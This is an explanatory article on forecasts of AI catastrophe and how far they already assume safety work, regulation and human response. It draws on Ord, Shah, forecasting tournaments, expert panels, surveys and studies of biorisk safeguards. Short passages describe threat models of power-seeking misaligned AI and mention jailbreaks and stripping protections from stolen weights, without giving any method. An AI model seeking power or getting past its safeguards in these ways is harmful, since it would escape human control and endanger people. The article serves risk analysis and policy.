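# Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the risk without mitigation

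## What does a forecast of AI catastrophe take for granted?

A forecast of AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), estimates the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or do it comparable and permanent harm, before a given date. AI researchers, philosophers and generalist forecasters have published estimates ranging from a small fraction of 1% to well above 10%. A forecaster who gives 1% has normally allowed for what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. The chance if they did nothing can be far larger.

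An asteroid example shows how a forecast can differ from the risk without mitigation. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit Earth in ten years unless it is diverted. Space agencies are certain to send a spacecraft to push it off course, and such missions fail one time in a hundred. A sensible forecaster would put the chance of impact at 1%, but that is no reason to cancel the mission, because without the mission the asteroid will hit. An unnamed reader made this point in a comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. The reader wrote that even people who were sure they would divert an asteroid could not conclude that diverting it was unnecessary, because choosing not to would raise the probability of impact.

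In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that, without mitigation, the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier roughly guesses that NASA's planetary defence office has since halved that risk. In 2022, its DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat but was big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier thinks that deflection with several years' warning may one day be close to certain, though it probably is not yet. The forecast chance of an impact from such an asteroid would then be near zero, but the world would still need the programme as much as before.

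### Forecasts, conditions and baselines

The 1% in the asteroid story is an *unconditional forecast*, meaning the probability a forecaster gives to an event, averaged over all the ways people might respond. If the forecaster thought the agencies might disagree over the cost and never launch, including that possibility would raise the average.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing assuming another is true. The chance of impact is zero given that the spacecraft arrives and works, and 100% given that it fails.

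*Mitigation* is anything people do to lower a risk, and the *no-mitigation risk* is the probability of catastrophe if a stated set of those efforts were absent. The set must be stated because the probability depends on which efforts it includes. If an asteroid is on course for Earth and only the deflection mission is removed, the impact is certain, but governments could still evacuate the region and store food. If those measures are removed too, the chance of mass death is higher.

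Past cases can mislead anyone estimating the no-mitigation risk. When agencies decline to launch a deflection mission, it is usually because the asteroid is going to miss. Impacts are therefore very rare among asteroids that nobody tries to deflect, but this doesn't show what would happen if the agencies ignored one that was on course to hit. Estimating the no-mitigation risk means considering the same asteroid without the mission.

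The *difference made* by an action is the change in probability that it causes, measured against a scenario called the *baseline*. Against a baseline with no launch, the mission lowers the chance of impact from 100% to 1%, a difference of 99 percentage points. If an engineer then proposes an identical spacecraft as a backup, the natural baseline is *business as usual*, in which present practices continue and nobody adds anything. If the two spacecraft fail independently, the backup lowers the risk from 1% to 0.01%. This difference is less than one percentage point, even though the spacecraft are identical, because business as usual already includes the first mission.

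The word "causes" matters in that definition because a forecast can fall without anyone having reduced the danger. Chevalier mentions the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025. The estimate then dropped as astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path, which nobody had changed. The philosopher Toby Ord made the same distinction for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). Humanity's response to the threat has lowered the risk by cutting emissions below the path they would otherwise have followed. Over the same years, climate scientists narrowed the likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring, from between 1.5 and 4.5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C. That made extreme warming look less likely without changing the actual danger. A forecast of AI catastrophe could likewise fall because people reduced the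 risk or because they learned that it had been smaller than they thought.

### The kinds of mitigation behind an AI forecast

Danger and defences are harder to separate for AI than for an asteroid. An asteroid is a natural object, and people build only the mission to deflect it, whereas people create both the danger from AI and the defences against it, often within the same organisation.

The least visible defence is ordinary product work. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so developers spend money on making their systems reliable and controllable whether or not they worry about catastrophe. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this invalidated the comparison between AI and asteroids, because companies have strong reasons not to build AI that becomes more capable without becoming more controllable. This makes it hard to define a no-mitigation baseline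 for AI.

There is also dedicated safety research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Some forecasters have said they expect it to help. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Eighty were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts of various kinds. Hadshar and the institute later collected the teams' written arguments. One team noted that AI safety had become a hot topic and might yield breakthroughs. Another reported that its more optimistic members expected built-in fail-safes and AI systems that keep other AI systems in check.

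A forecaster who assumes that a company will stop when its models reach a dangerous level of capability may be assuming more than the company has promised. Many developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protective measures they intend to apply as their models become more capable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than double the number a year before. The content of these frameworks is uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

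A forecaster who counts on regulation is mostly counting on laws that legislatures have not yet passed. The civil-society project CADE reported in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) that company frameworks are voluntary and that only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. In one team at the 2022 tournament, the optimists thought regulation would develop if and when AI became a risk, while the pessimists did not seem to think regulation was possible.

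Finally, a forecast may assume that people will react once trouble has started. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected smaller accidents to trigger protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of the world's population. One of the tournament's teams argued that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers would try to stop an AI system that set out to kill everyone.

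It is hard to say how far to rely on such reactions, and the Covid pandemic gives evidence in both directions. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people. Covid did so for a few months, but then the response split along national and political lines, and spending on defence against future pandemics stayed weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. But scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, when most experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years.

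Some forecasters have lowered their estimates of AI risk because they expected people to do more about it. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk for a study published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Over eight weeks, the median forecast in the more worried half fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of that half lowered their forecasts, and three of the six attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

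### Which outcome, and on what condition

Forecasts that look alike may also concern different events. In the 2022 tournament, a *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Emergency measures that come too late to prevent a catastrophe might still prevent extinction, so a forecaster can rely on them more when estimating the risk of extinction.

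Ord defines *existential catastrophe* as any permanent loss of humanity's whole potential, which includes more than extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues needed a definition that forecasters could put a number on, so they used extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI systems took permanent control of the world while billions of people lived on in reasonable comfort, that could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but would not be one by the study's.

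Confusion also arises when forecasters assume that AI will reach a certain capability. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without the assumption. Among the experts, the medians were 6% and 2%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question was not limited to extinction caused by AI.

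The higher figures are still estimates of the risk with mitigation. They are conditional on AGI arriving, and they reflect all the safety research, regulation and emergency response that the participants expected in a world with AGI. There might well be more of these in such a world than in one without it. The asteroid case is similar. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that could bring down civilisation at about 1 in 700,000. If astronomers have found such an asteroid on a collision course, the chance in the story above is 1%, with the mission still going ahead. It reaches 100% only on the further assumption that nobody launches the mission.

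A reader commenting on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that people quote p(doom) as though it were a constant of physics, without specifying how people respond to the risk. The reader added that effective worldwide regulation might make p(doom) much lower than it would be if people did nothing.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Forecasts matter for decisions partly because the standard way to weigh uncertain outcomes, *expected value*, depends on their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an outcome with value U and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U. A decision-maker adds up these products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the asteroid threatened a city of a million people, a mission that lowered the chance of impact by 99 percentage points would save 990,000 lives in expectation.

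Expected-value reasoning gives strange advice when an enormous payoff has a tiny probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares a 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ units of value with a certain gain of 10²⁰. The two have the same expected value, yet few people would treat them as equal. The programmer Bram Cohen gives another example in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. A stranger claims to be a stranded alien who needs $20 for repairs and will come back with "$1 bazillion" worth of resources for the human race. The story is almost certainly false, but the promised sum is so large that multiplying it by the minute chance that the story is true still gives $1 million, so the calculation recommends paying. Cohen calls this reasoning consistent but stupid, since a planet of people who accepted it would soon hand everything they produced to con artists. Philosophers call such a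 case *Pascal's mugging*, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A decision is *Pascalian* if it rests on a probability so small that ordinary expected-value reasoning becomes suspect.

Critics call efforts to reduce AI risk Pascalian. Narayanan and Kapoor are reminded of Pascal's wager when people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value and conclude that preventing it should always come first. A common reply is that forecasters put the danger at 1%, 5% or more, far higher than the odds on the stranded alien. But these are unconditional forecasts, which may not be the probability in dispute. In the asteroid story, the forecast of impact is 1%, but the risk without the mission is 100%, so the mission reduces the risk by 99 percentage points. A taxpayer whose money buys one bolt for the spacecraft may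 change the odds by less than one in a billion. It is unclear which of these probabilities critics mean when they call AI risk reduction Pascalian, and this is separate from the question of how small a probability must be before it is too small to act on.

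## Which published forecasts already count on safety work and regulation?

Most well-known estimates of AI risk allow for some response to the danger, but few forecasters have said how large a response they expect. Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah are among the few who have. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels gave participants no instructions about this, though some participants' written explanations show what they assumed. For the large surveys of AI researchers, the wording of the questions is almost the only evidence of what respondents assumed.

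### Forecasters who stated their assumptions

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next hundred years. The largest risk came from "unaligned artificial intelligence" (AI systems whose aims conflict with humanity's), which Ord gave a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. Hadshar, who compared these figures with those from the 2022 tournament, points out that Ord's period ends in 2120, not 2100.

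Ord expected humanity to respond to the growing risks with substantial efforts, and made allowances for that in the estimates. People who estimate future risks often assume business as usual instead, which for Ord meant that concern about the risks, and the resources devoted to them, stay at today's level. On that assumption, Ord's estimates would have been "substantially higher".

The book compares the situation to Russian roulette. Ord thought humanity was perhaps heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but that people would remove one before pulling the trigger, and might just manage to remove the other if they really tried. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver matches Ord's total risk estimate of one in six. Two bullets would make the risk one in three, so the comparison implies that the response Ord expects will halve the total risk.

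The comparison covers all existential risks together and gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Some of the extra risk under business as usual probably comes from AI, though. Risks other than AI contribute about 7 percentage points to Ord's total of 17. If AI risk stayed at 10% under business as usual, the others would have to more than triple to bring the total to a third. If the response halves every risk equally, the business-as-usual figure for AI is one in five, but Ord doesn't say in the passage that it does.

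Shah has said that Ord puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five if AGI arrives this century. This estimate is easy to confuse with the one in five above. It is higher than one in ten because it assumes that AGI arrives, but it still includes the response Ord expects.

Ord did not report business-as-usual figures because he thought these higher numbers would mislead readers by overstating the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. According to Shah, Ord also thinks forecasts are clearer without conditions, because it is usually unclear what a condition covers. For example, Ord's version of business as usual holds effort at its 2020 level, so it includes whatever safety research, company caution and regulation existed then. His business-as-usual estimate is therefore not the chance of catastrophe if people did nothing.

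In an online exchange, Shah put the risk from AI at one in ten if *longtermists*, people who regard protecting the long-run future as a leading moral priority, took no action. Many longtermists work on AI safety for that reason. Shah expected them to act and supposed that their action could halve the risk, which gave an unconditional forecast of one in twenty. Shah described the one in twenty as "very made up", even more so than the one in ten.

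The one-in-ten estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The interviewer, Asya Bergal, asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he complained that this felt far too confident for a prediction about the future.

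The answer changed as people repeated it. The written summary of the interview gave a 90% chance that AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even without additional intervention from current longtermists. A shorter version that appeared online gave a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. It left out the type of harm and whose intervention was meant, so a reader could take it to cover every kind of harm from AI, in a world where nobody did anything more about safety.

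Shah meant something much narrower. According to a note in the transcript, Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than humanity's, which excludes risks such as deliberate misuse. One reader pointed out that if the 90% applied to all the versions at once, AI would have almost no chance of causing a disaster other than extinction. Shah agreed that the version about longtermists was the best, and added that on another day the answer might have been 80% or 95%.

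Even Shah's 10% estimate of the risk without action by longtermists includes a good deal of mitigation. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and expected researchers to fix the underlying faults. As an example, Shah cited the large amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. Shah also thought that the institutions developing AI would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. In Shah's view, longtermists are only one of many groups that argue for caution, and the 10% assumes that the others continue to do so.

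Ord and Shah both put the risk at one in ten, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ord's allows for a substantial response and for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, while Shah's leaves out work by longtermists. Shah thought it fairer to compare Ord's estimate of one in five, given AGI, with Shah's own estimate of slightly more than one in twenty, which would make Ord about four times as pessimistic.

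Shah later raised both estimates after thinking more about the possibility that AI capabilities might jump suddenly. In the interview, Shah had put the chance of doom at 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. Accounting for such cases raised the estimate without longtermists from about 10% to roughly 15%, and the unconditional estimate from about 5% to roughly 9%. The estimated reduction in risk due to longtermists therefore grew from 5 percentage points to 6, but fell from half of the risk to about 40%.

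Shah also guessed that if longtermists did far more than expected, the risk might fall only to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because extra work brings diminishing returns. It could fall to 1 in 1,000 if their efforts were very successful. Shah made these guesses before the upward revision and said they depended heavily on the original estimate of 1 in 10.

Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind and remains fairly optimistic. In an interview recorded in December 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that most people in AI safety, unlike Shah, think AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah replied that no argument for expecting this by default is particularly compelling, though several make it plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work.

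The meaning of "by default" is no clearer here than it was in 2019. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, which produces the podcast, Wiblin says Shah thinks the kind of ordinary alignment techniques that Google DeepMind and other companies already use will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. That optimism depends on companies continuing to do safety work, and Shah thinks their safety teams are probably the biggest influence on how safe AI systems are at a technical level. Shah relies less on governments. If AI begins to speed up AI research, Shah expects technical safety research to mostly keep pace, but is not confident that governance will.

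### Forecasters whose explanations reveal their assumptions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best source on what forecasters assume about safety work and regulation. Over four stages, participants made forecasts on their own and then revised them in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute later counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Hadshar gives the two totals the other way round, which must be a mistake, because Hadshar also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

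The median forecasts of 0.38% and 3% for extinction by 2100 came from a question that included no assumptions about safety work or regulation, so each participant had to make their own.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other participants will say and score higher the closer they come. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar notes that it is unclear whether skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to predicting events so far away. A high score also doesn't show that someone correctly judged how people will respond to the risk, since the whole group might expect too much of that response.

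Some forecasters relied heavily on mitigation in their teams' explanations. One team thought it possible, perhaps likely, that laws and technical guardrails would limit the risk while AI was still at an early stage. A member of another team imagined that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live would pass laws to steer research in safer directions, such as a ban on training AI systems to "optimize humans". One team warned that people tend to underestimate defence in very uncertain, unprecedented situations.

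Other forecasters counted on people to keep dangerous systems out of AI's reach. Several did not believe that anyone would give AI sole control of nuclear weapons, and some expected awareness of the risks to prevent many of the imagined disasters. One team wrote that a human would always stay "in the loop". Another team thought that AI might make biological weapons more powerful but might also make countermeasures easier to develop. It added that antidotes and vaccines would take time to produce in quantity.

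Participants with higher forecasts doubted nearly all of this. One team argued that safety research was falling behind, citing another forecasting tournament in which people had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. Some thought that companies would put profit first, or that the threat was so strange that people would discount it. Others feared that armies would bring AI into decisions about nuclear weapons to respond faster to an attack. One team pointed out that if progress was rapid and the first attempt at making a powerful system safe failed, there might not be many more attempts.

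But many of the reasons for low forecasts had nothing to do with mitigation. Some participants doubted that anyone would build AGI in time. Others thought it nearly impossible to kill all but 5,000 people, since about two million live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. If all safety work stopped, forecasters who gave low figures for those reasons might barely change them, while any who were counting on laws and armies would have to raise theirs. The medians therefore include an allowance for mitigation, but its size is unknown because the explanations only summarise what each team discussed and don't show how many percentage points anyone took off for regulation or safety research.

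Some forecasters may also have adopted other people's assumptions. The background material for the AI questions listed earlier estimates, including Ord's. One participant, who put the chance of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and had not wanted to exceed it. If so, they relied, perhaps unknowingly, on an estimate in which Ord had already allowed for a substantial response to the risk. This is only one participant's impression, though, and the superforecasters' median was far below 10%.

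A forecast broken into steps can show where people's responses enter. Hadshar lists one by Joe Carlsmith, which estimates the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that building the relevant kind of system becomes possible and affordable and, if so, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it. He then gives a 40% chance that safe versions prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones cause great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%, but Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe is 5%.

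Safety research could change the 40%, since better techniques would make safe systems easier to build. Carlsmith's estimate falls from 14% to 5% because he expects humanity to escape permanent disaster in almost two-thirds of the cases where AI does a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Presumably people sometimes escape by regaining control of the systems. Without that possibility, the final figure would be closer to 14%.

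Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study had 22 participants, half sceptical of AI risk and half concerned about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave 20%. For a somewhat less extreme outcome, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the choice of outcome explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

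These forecasts were unconditional too. Three of the concerned participants lowered theirs as attention to AI risk grew, evidently because they expected that attention to do some good. This is the clearest evidence that the forecasts allow for mitigation. The sceptics may have thought the danger much smaller to begin with, so their lower forecasts don't show that they expected a response 160 times as effective.

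The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely an AI catastrophe was, using the same definition as in the tournament. The experts answered for a world in which AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and for one in which it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

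| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Unconditional | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the unconditional medians. The institute's summary of the wave includes superforecasters' medians for some other questions, but only the experts' medians for catastrophe.

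Like the tournament forecasts that assumed AGI, the rapid-progress figures still include mitigation. But optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society and policymakers less time to adapt. The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress by 2100 therefore reflects both weaker mitigation and more powerful AI systems, and the forecasts do not show how much is due to each.

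Some experts on the panel expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules, and most thought such an accident likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, was as likely as not to happen by 2035. An event by then would leave governments years to act before 2050, but the forecasts don't show how many experts expected them to.

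The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to prompt one. Those who expected it later thought governments would let companies' voluntary restraint replace regulation, or would regulate how people use AI after its release.

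On 12 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a sign that a government might step in, but the survey had just closed, so the experts could not take it into account. The suspension did not count as a restriction on release, because both models were already out.

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% for the median LEAP expert in 2026. The tournament's figure came from about 30 AI specialists, whereas LEAP also includes economists and policy experts. The lower median could reflect this different mix of people as easily as greater confidence in safety work, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress in mitigation.

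The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. These forecasts are also unconditional, but the institute has collected separate, preliminary ones for particular policy scenarios.

### Surveys that leave the assumption unknown

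The largest surveys of AI researchers give the least information about mitigation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Nearly all respondents answered the questions that mentioned extinction, with 97% answering one type and 95% the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

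Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a betting market on the results of the next survey, reproduces one of these questions. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (e.g., human extinction).

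This wording has respondents assume that the technology arrives but leaves them to make their own assumptions about what people do to make it safe. Two researchers could both answer 10% and still disagree greatly about the danger, if one pictures companies releasing machines only after years of testing under strict laws and the other pictures a race with hardly any rules. The question also has no end date, so a respondent could count on safety work that will not begin for decades.

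Respondents broadly agreed that research into reducing AI risks should have a higher priority, but this doesn't show whether they expected that to happen. Among those who thought the research essential, respondents who expected it to get too little support would give a higher probability of disaster than those who expected it to get enough.

Newer figures do not settle whether forecasters are already counting on safety work and regulation. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. One reader of the essay remarked that some of the optimists were surely allowing for a government ban or serious restrictions on the technology, but that nobody could say how many.

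### The estimates compared

The table sorts the main estimates by how much is known about the mitigation they assume.

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Mitigation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | | | |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% | A substantial response, beyond the efforts of 2020 |
| Shah, without longtermists | Catastrophe from AI with goals of its own | 10%, later about 15% | Ordinary researchers and institutions still act |
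| Shah, unconditional | The same | 5%, later about 9% | Longtermists act as well |
| **Partly revealed in explanations** | | | |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Some count on laws, safety research and human defence; others expect them to fail |
| Follow-up study, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) | Some of the concerned group count on growing attention to the risk |
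| LEAP, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% (experts) | Some expect warning events to bring protective rules |
| **Unknown** | | | |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Outcomes as bad as extinction | At least 10%, according to 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents | The impact question does not specify any |

Only Shah gives separate figures with and without a particular group's efforts, and even the higher figure assumes most other mitigation continues. A few researchers have since asked larger groups to compare scenarios directly. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its announcement, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, compares experts' estimates under business as usual with their estimates under "pragmatic mitigations".

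## How much do experts think safeguards would lower the risk?

One way to learn how much a forecast depends on mitigation is to ask the same person for two forecasts, one with a stated set of safeguards and one without. The gap between them then can't come from a difference in who answered, as a gap between two panels might. Sizeable groups of experts have given such pairs in two studies, one on epidemics that people might cause with AI's help and the other on 24 kinds of AI risk.

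### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

According to TIME, safety experts saw troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed, as a major obstacle for terrorists who wanted a biological weapon. Chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), can now give amateurs that kind of advice. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this might raise the risk of an epidemic.

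The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts collected from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard added to that scenario, it fell to 0.4%.

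The first kind applies to the AI models. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the *weights* private. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and try to strip out its protections. Developers would also have to defend their models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

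The second kind of safeguard applies to companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A customer can send them a genetic sequence and receive the matching material by post. At the time of the survey, the law did not require these companies to check what they were making. In the scenario with safeguards, the major economies require them to screen both customers and orders.

The whole package would lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points. That is about two-thirds of the risk in the scenario, and about nine-tenths of the 0.95 points that AI had added. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the package would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. If both yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the package would cut the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time from about 12% to about 4%.

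These calculations treat the medians as if one person had given them all. The median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another, so the median of the individual differences could be larger or smaller than 0.85 points.

The institute says the superforecasters' answers on AI capabilities were similar to the experts'. Both groups thought the safeguards could nearly cancel the added risk. In a comment under *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts have tended to be "relatively aligned" on such topics. They were much further apart on extinction in the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. Perhaps they disagreed less here because the question covered only one kind of harm in one nearby year.

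Even the 1.25% assumes some mitigation, because it removes only the listed safeguards. Police still look for terrorists, and health agencies still try to contain outbreaks. The same is true of an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which models epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza, and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%, "absent further mitigations". The 1% already allows for today's law enforcement, because one of the model's six parameters is the share of would-be attackers whom the authorities would still catch or stop.

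Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. The rough agreement with the larger study is weak confirmation, because Righetti also helped write that study and used data from a forecasting survey to build the model.

The experts' 0.3% baseline also depended on how fast they expected AI to improve. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% in another scenario, where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% in that scenario can give the scenario at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, two months after the survey closed.

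If the experts had known this, many would presumably have given a baseline well above 0.3%. Their estimate of the safeguards' effect would have applied to conditions closer to their own, rather than to a scenario they thought was years away.

### Revised forecasts after a laboratory trial

A model's score on a written test doesn't show whether it can help a beginner in a laboratory, so Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three central tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. About half the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could use both, including some models without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

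In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI. That is roughly five people against four, so there is no sign that AI helped, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models dated from summer 2025, and newer ones may be more useful.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecaster expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%.

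The participants, a different panel from the one in the safeguards study, also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The definition of an outbreak was slightly wider, covering any deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but answers varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

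Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results. The range of opinion narrowed considerably, though this may be partly due to seeing what others thought.

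Parry and colleagues report no forecasts with and without safeguards, but their results are relevant to how much safeguards could lower the risk. Blocking AI's help to would-be attackers removes little risk if that help is small. The forecasters thought that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their median forecast of an outbreak was 1.3% if half of the novices in a future trial succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did. The 0.85 points in the earlier study apply to a scenario closer to the 50% case, in which AI has made dangerous laboratory work possible for very many people. Screening DNA orders could also stop attackers who never use AI, so it might be worth having even if AI gives attackers little help.

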